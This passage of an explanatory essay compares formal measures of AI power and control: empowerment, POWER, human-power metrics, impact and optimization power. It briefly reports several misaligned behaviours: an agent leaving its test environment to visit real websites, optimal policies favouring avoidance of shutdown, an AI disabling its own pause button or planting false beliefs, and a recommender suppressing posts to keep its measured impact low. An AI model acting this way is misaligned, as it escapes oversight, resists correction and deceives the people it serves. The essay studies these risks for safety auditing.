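- **Reasoning:** removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Memory:** letting agents see their last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Model:** larger and newer models generally scored higher. Size clearly helped among the Qwen2.5 models, but not among the Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 models.
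- **Difficulty:** adding boxes or disks lowered effective empowerment relative to capacity, and the agents' rewards fell with it.

### Does it track success?

In these games, agents with higher effective empowerment also earned higher rewards. Song and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. On three of the sites, the correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each correlation was based on only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was only 0.39, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Simpler measures, such as how many different states an agent visited, predicted reward even less well.

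The reward was also discounted, so a success counted for less if it took more steps, which affects the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

| Site | GPT-4o: tasks completed | o3: tasks completed | GPT-4o: effective empowerment | o3: effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GitLab** | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| **Reddit** | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
| **Shopping** | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |
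| **Shopping administration** | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |

o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, but its effective empowerment was lower on all four. It usually took more steps to succeed. At least for these two models, effective empowerment seems to reflect how directly an agent completes tasks more than whether it completes them.

The other test used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. In the airline tasks, larger models had both higher effective empowerment and higher rewards. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, smaller models had higher effective empowerment. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, and EELMA counted these messages as influence.

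Qwen's score on the Reddit site was higher than its poor performance warranted because, in about 40% of its runs, it left the test environment and visited external websites, mostly the real Reddit. These visits distort the score as a measure of capability, but a safety auditor would want to know about them.

Song and colleagues also tried using the measure to detect when an agent gains access. They changed the shopping administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and log in themselves. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure also shows the size of the estimation errors. The result is promising because nobody had told EELMA that logging in was important, but the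 test only compared averages. It didn't measure how often an alarm based on this score would miss a login or go off by mistake.

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published comparable estimates for newer agents.

### Which differences count?

The main objection to empowerment is that it counts all distinguishable outcomes equally, however trivial they are. Suppose the AI under the majority rule can also write one of 256 messages in a log. If the outcomes include the log, its empowerment rises by 8 bits, about forty times what it gets from its vote.

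Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound that links empowerment to goal-based power. They also show how empowerment could mislead an AI assistant. In their example, a person has four possible goals and faces a board with seven switches. A robot decides whether the goals or the switches respond to the person's actions. With the switches on, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives eight options per step and 9 bits of empowerment in total. With the goals on, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possibilities and about 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would turn on the switches and leave the person unable to reach any of their goals.

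The usual remedy is to choose which differences count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, uses a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the state. For the release process, we could count only whether and when the change goes out. I think this is the right approach, but it loses much of the appeal of a universal measure, because someone has to decide what matters before measuring anything.

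The original definition also has the opposite problem, because it ignores influence that the agent cannot perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. This ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. Ignoring such influence makes sense for guiding an animal or a robot. But an AI may send an email and never learn what happened next, so an auditor should measure the AI's effect on the world rather than on what it observes.

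### Horizon and noise

Empowerment also depends on how far ahead we look. The table shows the AI's empowerment at the start of day 1 if we count the outcomes it can distinguish by the end of one, two or three days.

| Horizon | Veto rule | Delay rule |
|---|---|---|
| **1 day** | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **2 days** | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| **3 days** | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |

For the first two days, the possible outcomes are the same under both rules. Over three days, the AI can stop the release under one rule but not the other. A short test could therefore miss the most important difference between two systems.

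Klyubin and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. An agent on a grid could sense the rough direction of a signal as one of 16 readings. Near the source, it could produce any reading within four steps, which gave it the maximum empowerment of 4 bits. Farther away, it could not reach the other side of the source in four steps, and its empowerment fell to 2.81 bits. When they let it make longer jumps, its empowerment reached 4 bits everywhere they tested.

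Empowerment handles rare failures better than the yes-or-no definitions of control do. An AI that can get whichever of two results it wants 99% of the time has an empowerment of 0.92 bits. But empowerment falls very quickly as influence weakens. If the AI's vote only moves the probability of release from 47.5% to 52.5%, its empowerment is about 0.002 bits per change. Over a million changes, an AI that always voted in favour would still cause about 50,000 more releases than one that always voted against.

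When outcomes vary continuously, as positions do, an agent with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment, because it could choose between infinitely many outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the sensor to keep empowerment finite. Two researchers who assume different amounts of noise will get different empowerment values for the same agent.

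### What logs cannot show

For small systems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by repeatedly adjusting the distribution over actions until the mutual information stops rising. Larger systems are difficult because they have so many action sequences. An agent with ten actions has ten billion sequences of ten steps, and a language-model agent can type almost anything at each step. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls capacity "notoriously expensive to compute" and notes that researchers usually approximate it.

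EELMA is practical to run partly because it doesn't search for the maximum. On WebArena, training it took only about 5% of the resources needed to collect the logs. But it can learn only from actions that the agents took, so its estimate leaves out what an AI could do with a permission it has never used.

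## How many different goals could the agent achieve?

Empowerment counts every outcome an agent can select, including outcomes nobody would want or fear. We can instead ask how well the agent could do at each of many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their measure, POWER, is the normalised average value an agent could attain over many possible reward functions. They used it to examine the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power whatever their goals. Sceptics attribute this claim to people projecting human instincts onto machines.

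### Averaging over rewards

A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. POWER averages this value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \big] .$$

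The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward just for starting in $s$, which it does not control. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Otherwise, the values would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, an agent stuck forever in a state with an average reward of 1/2 has an average optimal value of 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but its POWER is 1/2 in both cases.

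In the release example, suppose each final outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that only the final outcome matters. An AI with no control gets 1/2 on average. The best of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$, so the AI's POWER is 4/5 under the veto rule, where it can choose from four outcomes, and 3/4 under the delay rule, where it can choose from three.

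Under the majority rule with reviewers who toss fair coins, the AI gets the result it votes for with probability 3/4. The better of two rewards averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so its POWER is

$$\frac{3}{4} \cdot \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{3} = \frac{7}{12} .$$

| | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **No control** | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| **Majority rule, each reviewer approves 90% of changes** | 0.53 | 0.08 bits |
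| **Majority rule, fair-coin reviewers** | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 0.19 bits |
| **Delay rule** | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| **Veto rule** | 4/5 | 2 bits |

POWER discounts weak influence less than empowerment does. Under the majority rule, POWER equals 1/2 plus one sixth of the probability that the AI's vote is pivotal, so halving that probability halves the excess over 1/2. If the AI's vote moves the probability of release from 47.5% to 52.5%, the AI has about 0.2% of the empowerment it would have if it decided alone, but 5% of the excess POWER.

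The discount factor determines how much the future counts in POWER, much as the horizon does in empowerment. A very impatient AI cares only about the next state. On day 1 that state is either "released" or "waiting on day 2", so the AI's POWER is 2/3 under both the veto rule and the delay rule.

Turner and colleagues constructed two environments, only one of which lets the agent choose an early state and a later state independently. The original form of empowerment, which considers only the end state, is the same in both environments at every horizon, but POWER tends to be higher in the one that allows independent choices. Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment to match this ranking by measuring information about the whole course of events.

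### Why optimal policies keep options open

On day 1 under the veto rule, passing the change releases it that day, while holding it leaves three outcomes open: release on day 2, release on day 3, or no release. If a patient AI's reward function makes passing the best choice, swapping the rewards for release on day 1 and release on day 2 makes holding the best choice. Every reward function that makes passing best therefore has a partner that makes holding best. But if the highest reward is for release on day 3 or no release, holding is the best choice both before and after the swap. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and holding is the best choice in 18 of them.

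Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Suppose the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled. Then, under some further conditions on the environment, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second action is. The first action also tends to lead to states with more POWER. Here the AI's POWER is 3/4 after holding and 1/2 after passing.

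Shutdown fits this pattern if we model it as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rearrangements of a reward function, at least when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads immediately to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

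However, seeking POWER is not always optimal. In another of the paper's environments, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The first state can lead to every result the second can, plus one more, but going there is a detour for an agent that doesn't want the extra result.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real AI systems rarely learn optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Assuming an optimal policy also produces odd POWER scores when the agent lacks information. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so anyone who can choose a ticket counts as able to win. Likewise, an AI that does not know the six-digit code for passing a change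 has as much POWER as one that does.

Their appendix addresses this by replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In its example, an agent has a vast number of actions, which lead to five possible end states. Two of these are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniformly distributed rewards, the agent's score is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five. Learning can therefore raise an agent's power even if its permissions stay the same.

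### When one agent's power limits another's

POWER also has a version for games in which several agents act once, at the same time. It fixes how the others play, draws agent $i$'s goal $t_i$ at random, and averages the best expected reward the agent could get:

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[ \max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}) \Big] .$$

Here $\sigma_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' strategies, and $f_i$ is agent $i$'s expected reward from action $a_i$. The figure of 7/12 comes from an example in which the other agents are two coin-tossing reviewers.

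In a game where the players' rewards always add up to a constant $c$, their POWER adds up to at least $c$. The sum equals $c$ only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0 in the earlier matching game, where $b$ wins if it picks the same option as $a$. If both always pick option 1, $b$ has a POWER of 1 because it is winning, and $a$ also has a POWER of 1 because it could win by switching. If both toss fair coins, each has a POWER of 1/2.

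An agent's POWER already assumes its best response, so playing better doesn't raise it, but does reduce opponents' chances to exploit mistakes. As players improve, total POWER falls towards $c$, where one agent's gain is another's loss. The total is greatest when everyone plays badly because POWER measures opportunities rather than shares of the winnings. For example, two beginners at chess can each have a way to beat the other. The theorem covers only complete opposition, so we can't use it to determine how scarce power is when a person and an AI share some goals.

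Another version models a human alongside an AI that learns far faster. Its developers acknowledge that it is of little use for analysing chess between well-matched players. Control of the centre of the board looks like power, but it serves only one goal, winning. The developers consider the assumption of much faster learning reasonable for very advanced AI, but less so for the period before it.

### A metric for people who make mistakes

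Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a metric of human power that an AI system could try to increase without knowing what anyone actually wants. For a person $h$ in state $s$, it is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta} .$$

Each goal $g$ is a set of states that the person might want to reach, and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, with an optional discount for delay. A person who can achieve any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power.

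The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much weight the metric gives to reliability. At $\zeta = 2$, which Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, a choice between two certain results scores 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results scores $\log_2 (4 \times 1/4) = 0$ bits, because the agent can achieve each result with a probability of only 1/2.

The metric also allows for human error. It models a person as acting partly from habit and partly by a rule that favours better actions without always picking the best one. Under this rule, an action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the person's estimate of the action's chance of success and $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. If an AI offers a menu on which each option achieves a different goal, setting $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$ gives the following values.

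| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the intended one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| **19** | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| **100** | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The best menu has about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, which is 19 here. An AI that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. But even with the best menu under this metric, the person picks the wrong option almost half of the time, so it probably offers more choice than most people would want.

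What a person can achieve also depends on their expectations of others' behaviour, which may come from social norms. The AI uses these expectations, which may be wrong, to predict what the person will do, then uses its own forecast of everyone's behaviour to estimate whether the person will succeed. In the model, people expect the AI to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates rather than for its realism. It gives the AI a reason to make commitments, such as labelling a button with what it will do when someone presses it.

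To combine several people, the metric converts each person's power into an effective number of goals, $X_h = 2^{W_h}$, and calculates

$$U = -\Big( \sum_h X_h^{-\xi} \Big)^{\eta} .$$

A higher $\xi$ gives more weight to the least powerful people, and $\eta > 1$ favours spreading power evenly over time. At $\xi = 1$, giving more options to someone who already has at least two never makes up for reducing another person's options from two to one. If two people have two options each, the sum inside the brackets is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If one of them is left with a single option, the sum exceeds 1 however many options the other gains.

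We can apply the individual metric to a reviewer under the majority rule, with $\zeta = 2$ and the goals "released" and "not released". If the other two voters toss fair coins, a fully rational reviewer achieves either goal with probability 3/4 and has $\log_2 (2 \times 9/16) \approx 0.17$ bits of power. An outsider with no vote scores −1 bit if a coin toss decides whether the release happens, and 0 bits if the release is certain. The outsider has no influence in either case, so the metric partly measures certainty rather than control.

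Setting $\zeta = 1$ would give the outsider zero both times, but *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the formula from axioms that rule this out. One axiom requires power to rise when an easier goal becomes more likely to be achieved and a harder goal becomes less likely by the same amount, which forces $\zeta$ above 1. When goals overlap, the metric can also credit people with results they don't control, so a goal such as "the sun rises" would add to everyone's total.

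### What an AI does with the metric

The 2025 paper tested the metric in a small grid with a robot and one person. A locked door that only the robot could open stood between the person and their goal, a green square. The robot did not know which square the person wanted, and its objective treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This supports the idea that an AI can help someone without guessing their goal. But there was only one person, so the experiment did not test how the metric trades one person's power against another's.

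Heitzig and Potham also derived mathematically what their objective would encourage an AI to do in some simple situations. The AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, because asking reduces human error and keeps the decision open for longer. In one model with a human error rate of 10%, it asks twice. But an AI that expected to be very helpful might disable its own pause button, and it might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs led to better cooperation. Maximising a measure of human power can therefore reduce human control over the AI itself. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find such failures.

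### Revealing a goal and reaching it

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this goal-based metric with empowerment through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal $G$ and the course of events $\xi$, so it measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s) ,$$

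where $A$ is the person's actions and $\mathfrak{E}$ is closed-loop empowerment.

The floor $B(s)$ comes from goal-based power. Suppose the possible goals are equally likely and mutually exclusive, and a person usually achieves the one they pursue. An observer can then usually guess the goal correctly from the result. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem in information theory, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information that the result carries about the goal. The middle step holds because the goal can affect events only through the person's actions. The last step holds because empowerment is the most information that any possible behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour, could carry.

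Under the majority rule with fair-coin reviewers, the floor, goal revelation and empowerment are all 0.19 bits for an AI that wants either a release or a block. Under the veto rule, all three are 2 bits if the AI's possible goals are the four outcomes.

Goal revelation and empowerment differ when an agent has influence that serves none of its goals. On the earlier board with seven switches, for example, the person has 9 bits of empowerment, but goal revelation is zero because someone pursuing any of the four goals would have no reason to touch the switches.

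Goal revelation can also be high when a person never achieves their goal. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. An observer who sees the outcome learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the interface so that pursuing each goal delivers the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the floor correctly falls from 0.53 bits to 0 because the person never succeeds. This assumes that the person doesn't notice the swap and adjust for it.

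To see how often the measures disagree in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments. The state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor in 41.8%. These environments had no useless switches or crossed wires, so the measures could agree much less in real systems.

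The paper also gives a lower bound that an operator could estimate from the logs of a deployed system. It needs the share of sessions in which users achieve the goal they pursued, $\bar{P}$, and the average number of possible goals that a session satisfies, intended or not, $\bar{K}$. With $N$ equally likely goals, chance alone would satisfy any given goal at a rate of $\bar{K}/N$, and

$$I(G;\xi) \;\ge\; \bar{P} \log_2 \frac{\bar{P}}{\bar{K}/N} + (1-\bar{P}) \log_2 \frac{1-\bar{P}}{1-\bar{K}/N} .$$

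If users have four possible goals and each session satisfies one of them on average, a success rate of 90% guarantees at least 1.37 bits. This lower bound falls to 0.21 bits at a 50% success rate, but rises to 0.42 bits at 0%, because consistent failure also reveals something about what people wanted. An operator checking whether users are losing control therefore needs the success rate as well as the bound. Measuring the success rate requires knowing what users were trying to do, which most logs do not record.

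### Does the choice of rewards do the work?

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions, often called a prior. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls this dependence the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems and cites the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, who argue that the theorems' conclusions come from the choice of prior.

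The veto rule shows how this can happen. If each outcome has an independent reward, holding the change on day 1 is optimal with probability 3/4. Now suppose the AI can attach any of ten release notes to a change it passes on day 1, and the model counts each version as a separate outcome. There are now 13 outcomes, and the added detail has made passing on day 1 more likely to be optimal than holding, with probability 10/13.

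The prior can also reverse a comparison between two agents. The table compares the AI under the delay rule with an AI that must either release the change on day 1 or block it permanently.

| POWER if… | Delay rule | Day 1 or never |
|---|---|---|
| **each outcome has its own reward** | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| **the reward depends only on whether the change goes out** | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They compare any reward function, or distribution over reward functions, with its rearrangements, so their theorems do not rely on one particular prior. But they count every rearrangement equally, and they acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice, since designers try to choose good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

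That reply concerns which goals AI systems will have, and counting rearrangements cannot settle that question. The prior is less of a problem when measuring what a system could do. An auditor can choose rewards that reflect the outcomes people care about, as in the second row of the table, and publish the choice with the result. But two auditors who choose differently may rank the same systems differently.

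### Comparing sets of futures

Oberman avoids the prior by comparing all the futures that two agents could produce. The comparison is groundwork for a model of an AI that only gives advice. A future here is a record of how much discounted time the process spends in each state and which actions the agent takes there. Let $\mathcal{F}(x)$ be the set of futures that an agent in situation $x$ can produce, including by choosing at random. Situation $x$ gives at least as much power as $x'$ when $\mathcal{F}(x) \supseteq \mathcal{F}(x')$.

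This is equivalent to $x$ being at least as good as $x'$ for every utility function. Adding futures to a set can never make the best available future worse. Conversely, if $\mathcal{F}(x')$ contains a future that $\mathcal{F}(x)$ lacks, then some utility function ranks that future above everything in $\mathcal{F}(x)$, because these sets are convex. An agent with that utility function is better off at $x'$.

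If we consider only final outcomes, the AI under the veto rule can produce every future that the AI under the delay rule can, plus futures in which the change never goes out. Any measure that never falls when the set of futures grows, such as POWER or empowerment, must therefore rank the veto rule at least as high. The two rules tie at 2/3 if the prior covers only goals that depend solely on whether the change goes out on day 1, but no prior can reverse the order. This guarantee doesn't cover the metric by Heitzig and Potham, because extra options can confuse people and lower their score.

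Many pairs of agents have no such ranking. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere, each of whom can do things the other cannot. In the release example, suppose agent A can guarantee either a release on day 1 or no release. Agent B can aim for any of the four outcomes under the veto rule, but hits its target only 70% of the time and gets each of the other three 10% of the time. B can't guarantee any outcome, and A can't produce a release on day 2 or 3, so neither set contains the other.

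| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **POWER, independent uniform rewards** | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| **Empowerment** | 1 bit | 0.64 bits |
| **Heitzig and Potham's metric, full rationality, $\zeta = 2$** | 1 bit | 0.97 bits |

B scores slightly higher than A on POWER, but A scores higher on the other two measures. To choose between them, we have to decide how much reliability matters compared with range.

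The order also cannot replace the theorem about keeping options open. On day 1 under the veto rule, passing and holding each allow a future that the other rules out, so neither set of futures contains the other. Any claim that most goals favour holding therefore still requires a way of counting goals.

Rare failures can also make two AIs impossible to rank, just as they can remove an AI's ability to force an outcome. If one attempted release in a million fails under the veto rule but none fails under the delay rule, neither AI counts as more powerful, even though their POWER and empowerment barely change.

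## How far does the agent move the outcome from what would have happened?

POWER and empowerment measure what an agent could do. To measure how much control an AI actually exercises, we have to compare what happens given its behaviour with what would have happened otherwise. This requires a baseline to replace the AI's behaviour and a way to measure the difference between the two outcomes.

### Total variation distance

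Let $P$ be the probability distribution over outcomes given the AI's actual behaviour, and $Q$ the distribution given the baseline. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event $E$:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E \, |P(E) - Q(E)| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_o |P(o) - Q(o)| .$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide whether the AI or the baseline handles a change, and show an observer only the outcome. The observer's best guess about which one handled it is right with probability $(1 + \text{TV})/2$.

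Under the veto rule, the change would never go out if the AI did nothing. The AI that flips a coin each day while the change is waiting releases it with probability 7/8, so the distance is 7/8. Under the delay rule, the change would go out on day 3 if the AI did nothing, and the distance for the same AI is 3/4. If we ignore the release date, the first distance is still 7/8 but the second is 0. The measure doesn't depend on how different two outcomes are, so delaying a release by a day counts as much as preventing it.

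The baseline matters even more than the level of detail. Suppose the AI votes for a change under the majority rule and each reviewer votes by tossing a fair coin. The change then goes out with probability 3/4. The table shows how much of that probability we would attribute to the AI's vote.

| What we put in place of the AI's yes vote | Release probability | Effect of the yes vote |
|---|---|---|
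| **A no vote** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **A fair coin** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **A person who approves 90% of changes** | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| **No third vote, and both reviewers must approve** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **No third vote, and either reviewer can approve** | 3/4 | 0 |

The AI casts the same vote in every row. An auditor who wants to know how much the outcome depended on the AI's choice should compare that vote with the opposite one. A company deciding whether to replace a human reviewer with the AI should use the third row, where the AI makes hardly any difference.

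We can't get $Q$ from logs alone. Suppose half of all changes are good, and the AI and both reviewers approve exactly the good ones. In the logs, a change went out exactly when the AI voted for it. Comparing the changes it voted for with those it voted against would give a distance of 1, but the AI's vote never affected the outcome, because the reviewers always agreed with each other. A safer method is to replace the AI's vote with a random one on some changes and see whether they go out.

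### The same rates or the same cases?

Two outcome distributions can match even though the AI's choice changes the outcome in every case. Under the earlier rule, a change is released if an odd number of the three voters support it, so switching any one vote reverses the result. If the reviewers vote by coin toss, the release probability is 1/2 whichever way the AI votes, so the total variation distance between the outcome distributions for a yes vote and a no vote is 0.

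Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines impact case by case, which avoids this problem. For a variable $W$, an actual policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi'$, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, \delta\big( W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon) \big) \big] ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for all the chance factors, which are the same in both versions, and $\delta$ is a distance. In the odd-vote example, $\varepsilon$ is the pair of coin tosses. If $\delta$ is 1 when the results differ and 0 when they match, the AI's impact is 1.

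Carey's example is a system that recommends posts. $W$ is the user's opinions, and the baseline is a feed of inert posts that leave opinions unchanged. We can't observe the same user under both feeds, and an experiment on two groups of users gives only the distribution of $W$ under each feed. When the case-by-case impact can't be measured, Carey suggests comparing these distributions instead. With the 0-or-1 distance, the total variation distance between them is the smallest case-by-case impact consistent with the experiment. The true impact could be much larger, as it is with the odd-vote rule.

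An agent can also have a small measured impact on an outcome because it is actively controlling it. Carey points out that an AI penalised for its impact on a variable has a reason to control that variable, since it does better by holding it near the baseline. If political content creators were pushing users towards extremism, a recommender penalised for its impact on users' opinions would have a reason to suppress the creators' posts, which would keep opinions near the baseline and its measured impact low.

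### How rare is a result this good?

Total variation distance has no direction, so an AI that ruins its own plans scores as well as one that carries them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008 that takes the agent's preferences into account. His optimization power, which he describes in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is based on the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high, in the agent's preference order, as the outcome it achieved:

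$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}} .$$

An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 2/8 of the possible outcomes are at least that good. Under the veto rule, an AI that gets its favourite of the four outcomes also scores 2 bits. It would score 1 bit for its second choice and 0 for its last.

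Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely in the agent's absence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, replaces the count with a default distribution, which describes what we would expect if the agent didn't act or took some default action. The score is $-\log_2$ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one that occurred. Suppose the default under the veto rule is a reviewer who flips a coin each day. An AI that most wants the change blocked, and blocks it, scores 3 bits, because the default reviewer blocks a change with probability 1/8. An AI that most wants a release on day 1, and gets it, scores 1 bit. If the default is that nobody acts, blocking scores 0 bits, and a release on any day scores infinitely many bits for an AI that ranks blocking last.

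The score for a single outcome also rewards luck, so the review averages it over the outcomes that an action could produce. Under the majority rule, with three fair coins as the default, an AI whose goal is a release scores 1 bit if the change goes out and 0 bits if it doesn't. Its average score is 3/4 of a bit if it votes yes, 1/4 if it votes no, and 1/2 if it lets a coin decide. Because the default already scores 1/2, only the difference from 1/2 shows whether the AI's vote made a release more or less likely.

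The measure depends on knowing what the agent wants. If we infer its preferences from the result, every result looks like exactly what it wanted, and thirty coin tosses would always show 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky argues that it's worth attributing goals to a system only if describing what it wants and how powerful it is shortens our total description of what happens. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already as short a description as we need.

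A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a high score need not be evidence of an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against there being one, even though that result had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without optimization.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that choosing the default distribution is "the entire problem". The default has to reflect, for example, that getting a taco takes much less effort in Berkeley than in a desert. The same reader imagined two buttons, one that delivers the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but their scores are hugely different. Another commenter replied that the measure is meant to show how surprised we would be by the result if we believed no optimizer was present. That seems a fair defence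 of the definition, but it makes optimization power depend partly on the observer's beliefs, so two auditors with different expectations would give the same AI different scores.

Using only a ranking loses information too. The second best of three outcomes might be almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst, and it gets the same score either way. To include the size of these differences, the review measures each outcome's value relative to the worst one. The score then depends on the worst outcome in the model, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The review gives no measure that avoids both problems.

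### What looking first can add

An agent can often do more if it observes the situation before acting. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on how much this helps when the aim is to make a system less disordered. Their measure of disorder is entropy. Let $X$ be the system's initial state and $C$ the controller's choice. Writing $\Delta H$ for the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop or open-loop controller achieves, they prove that

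$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C) .$$

The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is how much the controller has learned about the state, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most a controller could achieve without observing it.

Their simplest example is a single bit that the controller can leave alone or flip. Suppose the bit is a release flag that is equally likely to start on or off. If an AI can't see the flag, the odds stay even whether the AI flips it or not, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}} = 0$. An AI that can see the flag learns 1 bit and can ensure the flag ends up on, which removes 1 bit of entropy. An AI whose sensor is right 90% of the time learns 0.53 bits. If it acts on the sensor's reading, the flag ends up on 90% of the time, which also removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

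The AI needs information here only because of the actions available to it. If it had a button that set the flag to on, whatever its previous position, it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without observing the flag. In a chaotic system, by contrast, small differences grow at every step, and every action may make the system's state more uncertain. If the range of possible states doubles at each step, a controller has to learn at least 1 bit per step to stop that range from growing.

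*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) argues that a single observed bit can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization. This is consistent with the bound, which is easy to misread as saying that one observed bit can never improve the result by more than one bit. In an invented example that shows why, a box holds ten random bits and a hidden switch, which is equally likely to be in either position. If the AI enters the switch's position, all ten bits become 0. Otherwise they stay as they were. The box starts with 11 bits of entropy, including one for the switch.

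- An AI that guesses is right half of the time. It leaves 6 bits of entropy on average over the two positions and the tape, so it removes 5.
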